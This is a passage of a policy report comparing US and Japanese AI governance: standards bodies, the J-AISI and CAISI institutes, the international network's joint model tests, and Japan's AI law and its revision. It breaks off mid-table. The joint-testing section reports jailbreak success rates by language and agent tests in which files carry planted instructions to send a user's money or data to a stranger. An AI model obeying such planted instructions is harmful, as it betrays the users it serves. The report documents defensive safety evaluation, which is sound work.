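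Public procurement could also spread the standard. ISMS-AC's slides show that 8,470 organisations held information security certificates under its accreditation at the end of fiscal 2025, and list bidding conditions as one reason to get certified. ISMS-AC offers this as a precedent for AI certification, but doesn't describe any tender that requires ISO/IEC 42001. In the United States, government buyers may look to domestic guidance instead. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to comment on NIST's work on AI agents before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements.

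ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It contains no auditable requirements, so companies can follow it but cannot be certified to it. Peter Deussen, a German expert, edited the text. For the two governments, it is mainly a reference. A diagram by J-AISI (2025) includes its final draft and ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that Japanese companies can reach through the AI RMF, although they can now read ISO/IEC 42001 directly in its national version.

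### What J-AISI and CAISI do

Supporting SC 42 was one of the first tasks of J-AISI's standards team. J-AISI reports that in the year to March 2026, team members served as secretaries of Japan's national committee for SC 42 and for WG 1 and JWG 6. They coordinated the review of texts on which Japan had to vote, and J-AISI took part in SC 42's general meetings in India and Australia. They also chaired the committees that drafted the Japanese versions of ISO/IEC 42006 and of ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing the impact of AI systems. The research institute AIST chairs the national committee, so J-AISI acts more as a secretariat than as a delegation leader.

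Japan's own priority in SC 42 is human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task. J-AISI set up a group of accreditation bodies, certifiers and researchers to work out how an assessor might judge such a team. Certifiers normally assess organisations, products and people separately, but a factory could have a certified management system, a robot that passed its tests and a qualified operator, and still have accidents because the operator trusts the robot too much. In *AI規正論2.0* ("A theory of AI regulation 2.0", 2025), Fumio Shimpo (新保) proposes certifying products and management systems together, and regards this kind of safety assessment as a Japanese strength.

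The US institute has put more of its recent standards work into AI agents. In February 2026, CAISI launched a programme on standards for them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the programme into three parts. First, NIST would write voluntary guidelines to inform standards led by industry. Second, it would help developers remove obstacles to shared protocols, the rules by which agents communicate with each other and with other software. Third, it would do research on agent security and identity. An agent that buys an airline ticket, for example, must be able to prove whom it is acting for and how much it may spend. CAISI asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and NIST asked for responses to a paper on identity and authorisation by 2 April.

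The first part of NIST's programme includes maintaining American leadership on agents in international standards bodies. NIST describes the wider aim as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". J-AISI's certification study similarly aimed to formulate "a winning scenario for Japan". Both institutes treat standards partly as industrial policy, so each has a reason to bring its own proposals to SC 42 first, though they can still cooperate.

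AI agents would be an obvious subject for a joint proposal. The Japanese-led group on applications plans to identify possible projects on agents within three years, and the American-led group on data plans to work on data management for agents within one year. But SC 42's plan describes these as separate projects and mentions no joint US–Japanese proposal.

J-AISI's *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026) ("Conformity assessment sub-working group: activity report for fiscal 2025") has a section on cooperation with the United States, but it doesn't mention a shared position in SC 42 either. The section covers the crosswalk and the 2025 memorandum, which promises joint work on industry standards. J-AISI's talks on certification that year were with European, British and Canadian bodies, and the only American participant the report names is Microsoft. American and Japanese experts meet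 regularly in SC 42 and may well agree in private, but the public record shows only that both countries are members.

Similar US and Japanese votes would be weak evidence of coordination. Members passed the *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) unanimously unless the text noted otherwise, and a unanimous vote does not show whether two of the members coordinated.

### Standards when policies diverge

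Supporters of international standards can argue that they keep countries aligned when governments disagree. SC 42 has had the same American chair under three presidencies, and its texts do not change with the administration. In July 2025, the same month the White House instructed NIST to remove climate change from the AI RMF, SC 42 published a report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, covering energy-related matters such as workload and carbon impact. The US government can revise NIST's framework on its own but would need other countries' votes to revise an ISO standard.

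Companies also have commercial reasons to keep using a standard. Once a Japanese supplier and its American customer both organise their work around ISO/IEC 42001, neither has much to gain from abandoning it after an election. Gunji calls the standard a practical tool that connects Japan's guidelines with foreign regulation.

This argument is fairly strong for ordinary business AI but much weaker for frontier models, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure what a model can do. Google's certificate shows a Japanese ministry that an auditor found a working management system in the part of the company it examined, but not whether Google's next model could find and exploit flaws in a Japanese power company's software. J-AISI accepts part of this objection, writing that certification of management systems alone cannot be said to achieve AI governance. It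 adds that one-off assessments work poorly for systems that keep changing.

SC 42 has more technical work under way. Its new projects cover AI incident reporting, risks in generative AI and a series on testing, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) reports that standards on red teaming are in development. These could eventually help two institutes run the same test in the same way. But under the committee's plan, several parts of the testing series are about three years away, and possible work on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) is at least five years away. J-AISI says that AI products are replaced monthly or quarterly. A standard that takes four years to write can still define terms and good procedure, but a list of dangerous capabilities that took that long would be out of date when published.

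SC 42 also cannot require a developer to hand over a model, so even a perfect international test would not give J-AISI access to an unreleased American system.

### The pull of European standards

For Japanese exporters, European standards may matter more than anything agreed with Washington. The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards for meeting them. If the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. These harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them has to prove compliance in another way.

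ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically have this status. The European bodies drafted a separate standard for quality management under the act, prEN 18286, and opened it to public comment in October 2025. A Japanese robot maker certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse many of its procedures and records but could not assume that its certificate satisfied European law.

Japanese manufacturers are used to this system. Many already put the CE mark on machines, medical devices and electronics to declare that the products comply with EU law. J-AISI has discussed the EU's harmonised standards with the chair and vice-chair of the responsible committee and studied the AI Act with Kyoto University. American exporters face the same requirements. The EU can refuse a non-compliant product access to its market, whereas neither the US AI RMF nor Japan's guidelines carry any such penalty.

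SC 42 and the European standards bodies can also develop texts together under long-standing agreements, although SC 42 listed the application of those agreements among its challenges in 2024. For example, SC 42 planned a joint ballot with the European committee and the IEC's safety experts on the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which covers the functional safety of AI in equipment that could injure someone if it failed. A shared text would mean less duplicate work for a Japanese robot maker, and Japan can vote on it in SC 42 but not in the European bodies.

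## Joint model testing and the change of the US institute's mission

Two institutes can run the same test on the same model within weeks, whereas an international standard takes years to write. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the International Network, a group of government AI institutes and offices, published the results of three joint testing exercises. The US institute helped lead the first, and Japan had a large part in the other two. By the time the results of the third came out, the US government had renamed its institute and changed its mission.

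### The launch in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US AISI took the chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The meeting covered synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Japan and Singapore chaired the session on testing in several languages.

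The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described their purpose as safety. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), they said they hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". TIME reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the participants, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people."

Even then, the US government kept its most sensitive testing outside the network. On the same day, it announced a taskforce, led by the US AISI, to test models for national security risks such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. Its members came from American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. Japan could use the network to share methods with the US institute, but not to gain access to the taskforce's work.

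### The pilot exercise

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, with some input from other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, so they didn't need a developer's permission. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and chose three public benchmarks even though models already scored close to the maximum on some of them.

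On a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. When the three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final answer from the model's text. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

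The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would invent an answer. The F1 score balances how much of the model's answer is right against how much of the right answer it contains. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. There was no error to correct this time, but the American team had written more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the others had given it basic instructions. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. The American approach suits an institute that wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

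The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and J-AISI could help with that.

### Testing safeguards in Japanese

The network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. This part of the exercise tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording a request to get past a model's safeguards). A third model judged whether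 each response was acceptable, and human graders checked its judgments.

J-AISI translated AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of risky questions, for the other teams and translated the remaining prompts into Japanese. It also ran the Japanese test independently to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results, and its staff graded the Japanese responses from Singapore's run.

Averaged over the languages, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English. But the averages did not show a serious weakness in Japanese. On 251 prompts that tried to override a model's instructions, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Attacks on the other succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. A Japanese bank that relied on an English safety test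 of the first model would have badly underestimated how easily a customer could manipulate its chatbot.

On the AnswerCarefully questions, the first model did slightly better in Japanese, with 91.7% acceptable responses against 89.6%. There were only about 50 questions, so the difference is one answer.

The automated judge disagreed with the human graders most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of responses. J-AISI looked more closely at 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. Its graders found 81 unacceptable responses from one model, and the judge caught 41 of them. They found 30 from the other model, and the judge caught 11. The judge never rejected a response that the humans accepted, and J-AISI considered it promising as a screening tool. That seems generous, since the judge missed about half of the unacceptable responses.

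Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was accepting responses that gave harmful help after a warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this response because of the warning, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

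J-AISI also found two problems with the method. Its graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the real rate of disagreement could be higher. In one part of the test, 62% of responses to Japanese prompts were in English, so it is hard to tell whether graders were assessing a model's Japanese safeguards.

The UK led a smaller part on cybersecurity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes running Mistral Large on 40 hacking exercises from a public benchmark, Cybench, and on 13,000 prompts from France, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the material, and Japan compared the model's performance in Japanese and English. The US institute contributed input and analysis. This is the only test for which the published reports show both Japanese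 and American staff as contributors, apart from any general input Japan gave to the pilot.

### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025 for a network meeting in Vancouver, tested AI agents. An agent can do harm directly, by sending an email or moving money, so testers have to examine its actions as well as its final answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by the UK. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists Japan as a leader of the exercise.

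For the first part, the teams prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. The tools imitated functions such as email or file search without affecting the real world. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged them.

In some tasks, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, an innocent user asked the agent to read a file that contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did what the user asked and ignored the planted instruction. In the remaining tasks, an innocent user unknowingly made a risky request, for example by asking the agent to post several tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked what to do.

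J-AISI translated the tasks and tools into Japanese and graded the results. Together with Australia and South Korea, it also checked Singapore's grading of the English version. These are the pass rates from J-AISI's analysis:

| Type of task | First model, English | First model, Japanese | Second model, English | Second model, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 49% | 44% | 33% | 27% |
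| Innocent user, planted instruction | 66% | 58% | 8% | 13% |
| Innocent user, risky request | 68% | 72% | 28% | 35% |

The differences between English and Japanese are too small to mean much. There were 93 tasks with a malicious user, 38 with a planted instruction and 25 with a risky request, and the agents attempted each task only once per language. The second model's apparent improvement from 8% to 13% amounts to about two tasks. The gap between the two models is much larger, so choosing the safer model would have helped a Japanese user more than switching to English.

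Across all nine languages, the better model passed about 46% of tasks and the other about 23%. Seah and colleagues note that these rates are well below those for chat responses in the second exercise, although the models and tasks differed.

An agent can also pass the test because it is incompetent. Canadian analysts found that planted instructions in Farsi often failed because the agents could not use the translated tools well enough. They expect such agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An institute would therefore have to repeat the test for each new generation of models, in Japanese as well.

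J-AISI's figures also show that an overall score can mislead, because the automated judge's errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. On Japanese tasks with a malicious user, the judge passed the first model 57.8% of the time, while human graders passed it 44% of the time. On tasks with a planted instruction, the judge was far too strict, passing the model 28.9% of the time against 58% for the humans. Singapore had addressed one of J-AISI's complaints from the previous exercise by keeping the judge's verdicts on a separate sheet from the graders' sheet.

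In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly released models on Cybench and on 79 easier hacking tasks, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the text an agent could process per task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Repeating a task more than five times did little to reduce uncertainty.

Reading the agents' logs was more useful. The testers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A government that looked only at the scores would have mistaken some of these faults for a lack of hacking skill.

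Seah and colleagues do not list the United States among the nine participants. A notice from the Japan AI Safety Institute refers to ten countries, but that may be the network's total membership. The testers did use a version of Cybench that the US institute had written and published. However, this was not joint work between the two institutes, because Japan had no listed role in the cybersecurity part of the exercise.

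None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The exercises brought the members closer to shared tests but gave J-AISI no early access to American systems.

### How the US AISI became CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its statement. Lutnick said that governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

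Much of the work stayed the same. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI remained part of NIST and would still write guidance and evaluate models. CAISI would also still make voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the Commerce Department's description of CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research.

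The department narrowed the risks that CAISI should study to those it considered demonstrable, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list of tasks did not include synthetic content, one of the main subjects in San Francisco. The department also gave CAISI new work on foreign competition: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems, and defending American companies abroad against regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

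Defending companies against foreign rules is hard to reconcile with chairing a network meant to develop common practices. This tension was probably a bigger problem for the EU, which has binding rules for these companies, than for Japan, which had just passed an AI law without penalties.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a larger role in national security. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to study the risks of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It was also to examine Chinese models for political bias, help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Its tasks under the plan did not include joint testing with Japan.

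CAISI has since grown from about 30 staff in June 2025, according to J-AISI's slides, to about 60 in March 2026, according to J-AISI's annual report. In 2026 it has worked on standards for AI agents and continued to evaluate models with American companies. The US government has also begun to restrict access to some of the strongest models.

### The network's new name and leadership

The network dropped the word "safety" half a year after the US institute did. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits CAISI's mission better, but the British institute had also moved away from the word, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

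The US remained chair through the summer of 2025, with the UK as secretariat, according to slides J-AISI published that August. Since then, the UK seems to have taken over much of the practical leadership. The British government announced the new name, and its institute published the network's joint document on AI evaluation in February 2026, when the members met in India. J-AISI does not name the current chair in its account of those meetings.

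### What changed for J-AISI

J-AISI's annual reports of February 2025 and March 2026 offer the best available comparison of its work before and after the American change.

| | Report of February 2025 | Report of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work with the US institute or government | Two crosswalk tables; a translation of the AI RMF checked with US officials | No new joint product |
| Other contact with the US | Meetings and surveys of US policy | Exchange of views; a survey carried out with a US research firm |
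| Work with the network | Launch; session on languages chaired with Singapore | Reports on two joint tests; three further meetings |
| J-AISI staff | About 30 | About 30, with a government plan to double the number |
| Budget | Not given | Not given |

The most noticeable change is the lack of a new joint product with the US institute. This is partly to be expected, because the crosswalk and the translation were finished. J-AISI and CAISI may also have done work together that neither has published. But the later report does not mention the technology memorandum that the two governments signed in October 2025, and the only new American agreement it describes is with a company, Anthropic.

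J-AISI kept its name despite the American change of language, along with an almost identical definition of AI safety, which still includes fairness, privacy and transparency. In slides from 30 June 2025, it gave the British and American AI safety institutes as examples of its foreign partners. By 1 August it had removed both examples and referred only to relevant organisations in other countries. Both institutes had changed their names by then, so J-AISI may just have been removing outdated names.

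J-AISI's priorities changed, though mostly for domestic reasons, and its new activities do not resemble CAISI's work on national security. In September 2025 J-AISI released free software that companies can use to test their own AI systems, and about ten companies then joined a group to improve it. More than 30 organisations took part in J-AISI's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification. The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined the bodies that support the institute. J-AISI also published guides for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer.

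J-AISI's plans are closer to the American model. It wants to build a facility for independent evaluations, use it to study the misuse of frontier models, and collect information on AI-assisted cyberattacks. The doubling of its staff comes from the AI Basic Plan, which the Japanese cabinet adopted in December 2025. Japan was therefore preparing for more technical testing after its published joint work with the US institute had stopped.

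### Continued work or a lost partner

MacKenzie sees the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI has added staff and continued its evaluations, which supports this view. The network's use of CAISI's Cybench code also supports it, and shows that Japan can benefit from American technical work without a bilateral agreement. If safety work means testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, CAISI may well be doing more of it than the US AISI did.

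Carvao (2025) argues instead that the new name reflected a real shift from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Japan would then lose a partner in working on the broader idea of safety that J-AISI still holds. J-AISI can discuss hacking tests with CAISI, but CAISI will probably be less interested in fairness or synthetic content.

The evidence supports MacKenzie on CAISI's own testing, but Carvao's view better fits the relationship with Japan. The renaming in June 2025 cannot explain all of the change, because the US institute had only a supporting role in the second exercise four months earlier, and Japan had never led a test with it. Japan mainly lost the prospect of closer cooperation, along with a partner that had helped it compare guidelines and settle translations.

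Other institutes have filled part of the gap. J-AISI's clearest technical partnership is with Singapore, which led the multilingual and agent tests with it and also runs a regular red-teaming event. Japanese security companies joined J-AISI at that event in January 2026. South Korea and Singapore have also run a test on their own, without the rest of the network, to see whether agents leaked data in 12 realistic tasks, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. J-AISI has reported no such two-country test with CAISI. In March 2026, J-AISI wrote that it was watching how the US government worked with private companies and that Japan needed to look for similar cooperation.

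## Japan's AI Promotion Act compared with US rules for frontier models

None of the International Network's published joint tests involved an unreleased model. A government needs the developer's voluntary cooperation or a law to examine such a model, or to learn about an accident the developer would rather not disclose. Japan has had a national AI law since 2025, but it carries no penalties. The United States has no national law on frontier models, though California and New York have passed laws with fines. In November 2026 a Japanese government working group also proposed penalties, in a proposal closer to California's law than to federal policy.

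### What the Act contains

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters took effect on 1 September, according to Cabinet Office slides from November 2025.

Japan's AI Promotion Act closely follows the February 2025 interim report of the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会). The study group met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. The two bodies recommended a central body to direct AI policy, a national strategy, guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, and state inquiries with which companies would cooperate. Ministries would continue to deal with risks in their own sectors under existing laws.

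The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* is ten pages long in the government's English version (Japanese Law Translation, 2025). Its purpose, under Article 1, is to promote AI research, development and use to improve citizens' lives and the economy. Article 1 does not mention risk, but under one of the basic principles in Article 3, transparency and other measures are necessary because people who develop or use AI for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods may make crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement easier. The other principles include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan and taking a leading role in international cooperation.

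Japan's AI Promotion Act defines AI very broadly, as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with information systems that use such technology to turn an input into an output. This covers both a factory camera that spots scratched paint and a frontier model. The Act has no threshold for computing power or capability and no separate rules for the strongest models.

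Articles 4 to 8 of Japan's Act give duties to almost everyone. The national government makes policy and should use AI in its own offices. Local governments adapt the policy to their areas, and universities should try to do research and train specialists. Citizens should try to deepen their understanding of AI. Companies "must cooperate" with government measures. They should also try to use AI actively, which is an unusual duty for a law to impose.

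This duty to cooperate, in Article 7, is the one that matters for a frontier developer. According to a One Asia Lawyers newsletter (2026), Article 7 is in substance the only one of the Act's 28 articles that applies to companies. The duty is firmer than the one for universities, which only have to "endeavor" to cooperate, but the Act sets no consequence for refusing. It covers anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* advises foreign companies planning AI business in Japan to take the Act into account.

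The prime minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all the other ministers are members. It drafts the AI Basic Plan and coordinates the ministries. Under Article 25, it can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies, including IPA, which houses J-AISI. It can also ask private companies for help if it finds this "particularly necessary", but they can decline. The Act does not mention J-AISI.

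Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to granting an investigative power. Under it, the government collects information on AI trends, analyses cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and considers how to respond. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures", a phrase the Act does not define. Article 16 does not give officials the right to enter an office, demand a document or order a company to change a model.

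Article 13 also requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and the headquarters adopted a set on 19 December 2025. They are voluntary, like the AI Guidelines for Business. But One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to treat the lack of penalties as permission to do nothing, because in practice the two sets of guidelines fill the gaps in the Act.

### If a model caused serious harm

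Suppose a criminal gang uses an American company's newest model to find a flaw in a Japanese hospital group's software, then copies patients' records and shuts down the computers on the wards. The Cabinet Office presents the AI Promotion Act as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws, so the government would take most of its first steps under older laws.

The police would pursue the gang for offences such as unauthorised computer access. They could ask the developer for the gang's account records, but if the records were in the United States, the police would probably need American help to get them. The developer would not normally have committed a crime unless it knew what its customer was doing and helped.

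The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, would focus on the hospital group, which had a legal duty to keep the records secure. The commission can demand a report and order the group to improve its security, and disobeying such an order is an offence. It could act against the developer only if the developer had itself mishandled personal data. It took a similar step in June 2023, when it warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive information without consent.

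Industry regulators' powers are similarly limited. If a bank had relied on the model and exposed its customers to fraud, the Financial Services Agency could order the bank to improve its operations, which might mean no longer using the model, but the agency could not order the developer to withdraw it. Existing law therefore gives the Japanese government more power over Japanese companies that use a frontier model than over the foreign company that built it.

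The hospital group could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to prove fault with little access to the developer's internal tests. Victims do not have to prove negligence under Japan's Product Liability Act, but the act covers only movable goods. It could apply to a defective surgical robot, but probably not to a model that the hospital's attackers accessed over the internet.

The AI Promotion Act would add little until then. The government could open an inquiry under Article 16 and ask the developer what its safeguards had missed, whether other customers had tried the same thing and what it intended to change. J-AISI could test the public version of the model to see whether the attack still worked. The government could then advise the developer to strengthen its safeguards and warn other hospitals.

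If the developer did not answer, the Act would give the government no way to compel it, whether by fining it, inspecting its offices or suspending its service. Officials could publicise the refusal or ask Washington for help. Ministries could also stop buying from the company, which is a real threat because the government's own AI service, GENAI, is open to 180,000 employees.

### The AI Basic Plan and its revision

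The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, under the slogan "Japan Rebooted". Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for a fuller version by summer 2026, with investment targets, institutional reforms, training and a data strategy. According to Cabinet Office slides from April 2026, working groups discussed each of these subjects in February and March, and one group held three meetings on strengthening J-AISI.

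The revision was under way before AI-aided cyberattacks became its most urgent subject. The government released a draft on 19 June 2026. According to *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), by the news agency Jiji Press, the government used the draft to stress the growing risk of such attacks, with advanced models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and to promise more cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers. The Cabinet adopted the final text on 14 July (Cabinet Office, *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan*, 2026).

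Most of *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is about using and building AI. The government wants to use AI in factories, hospitals, farms and public offices, and wants Japan to become a leading maker of industry-specific AI and AI-controlled robots. Governance is one of four sections, as it was in the draft of the first plan, but the section assigns J-AISI considerably more work than the three provisional tasks it had in 2024.

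J-AISI is to evaluate "highly capable frontier AI" proactively to deter events that threaten national security. It is to assess how good models are at cyberattack and defence, and to collect and share information from abroad on incidents and weaknesses in AI systems. It is also to help write guidelines for the safe use of AI agents and contribute to international standards. The plan makes J-AISI the centre of wider work on technical controls and sharing information during a crisis.

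The government promises to recruit more technical specialists for this work and develop a proper environment for evaluations. It also wants a way to feed J-AISI's results into the ministries' rules, guidelines and daily work. In the hospital example, if J-AISI found that a model was unusually good at breaking into medical software, the health ministry would receive that finding in a form it could act on. The new tasks make J-AISI's work more like CAISI's, especially on national security.

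The plan is more modest about the relationship with Washington. Japan will promote "exchanges of views" on evaluation and standards with CAISI, the British institute and others through the International Network. This item does not commit anyone to joint testing or to sharing results from unreleased models. Elsewhere, the government says it will work more with foreign agencies and developers on cybersecurity.

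Japan also wants to use frontier models for its own defence. Under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, the government plans to use them to look for weaknesses in critical government systems, and to try the approach in fields such as finance before extending it to others. This gives Japan a strong reason to stay on good terms with the American companies that make the models. But the plan also warns against excessive dependence on any one country or company, and calls for "AI Sovereignty" in government, defence and critical infrastructure.

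The plan also promised a review of the AI Promotion Act. The Act already required the government to review how the law was working and change it if necessary, and by July 2026 ministers wanted to apply that requirement "proactively and continuously".

### From guidance to penalties

A Cabinet Office working group first met for the review on 28 October 2026, heard from six companies on 11 November and had an outline of its conclusions a week later. During the review, on 6 November, the government announced an emergency cybersecurity package, including AI and cyber rescue teams, after a wave of attacks, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

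The online newspaper 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* ("Outline for revising the AI Act: penalties only for failing to report or obey orders") that the working group still considers it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such. Its outline would make an exception for AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, or that might behave unexpectedly and cause grave disruption.

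Providers of such AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could also demand reports, recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them. A company that failed to take a safety measure would face a penalty only if it then failed to report or defied the government, which the working group calls "indirect" penalties. J-AISI would get a larger role, though the outline does not specify it.

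In the hospital example, the developer would have to report the attack if it counted as serious harm. If officials found the report vague, they could demand the results of the developer's tests. They could then recommend that the developer block certain requests, and order it to do so if it refused. The penalties would apply only at the end of this sequence, or if the developer withheld a report.

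The working group would cover foreign services if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. It would be cautious about placing the same duties on a Japanese company that only builds someone else's model into its product, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. A company in Osaka, for example, could probably sell an insurance tool based on an American model without taking on all of the developer's duties.

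On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. It would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports possible fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, and possible prison terms of up to a year for individuals. Officials could also inspect companies whose safety measures were inadequate. The outline of 18 November did not include these figures, and the details may change before the bill reaches the Diet. The Act in force still had no penalties in early December 2026.

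### Federal and state rules in the United States

No federal statute requires an American developer to report a serious incident, let the government test a frontier model or wait for approval before releasing it. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The government can still use other powers to restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered limits on access to Anthropic's strongest models.

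California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

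California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the attack on the Japanese hospital group killed nobody and cost $20 million, the developer would probably not have to report it in California. The Japanese working group has not yet defined "serious harm", so Japan could end up with a stricter test than California's.

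New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought the two closer together, and it applies from January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee compliance.

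President Donald Trump tried to stop state AI laws with an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. The order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list, and called for a draft federal law to override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law on its own; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

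*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

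| | Who must report | Who may test | Who may block a release | Penalty |
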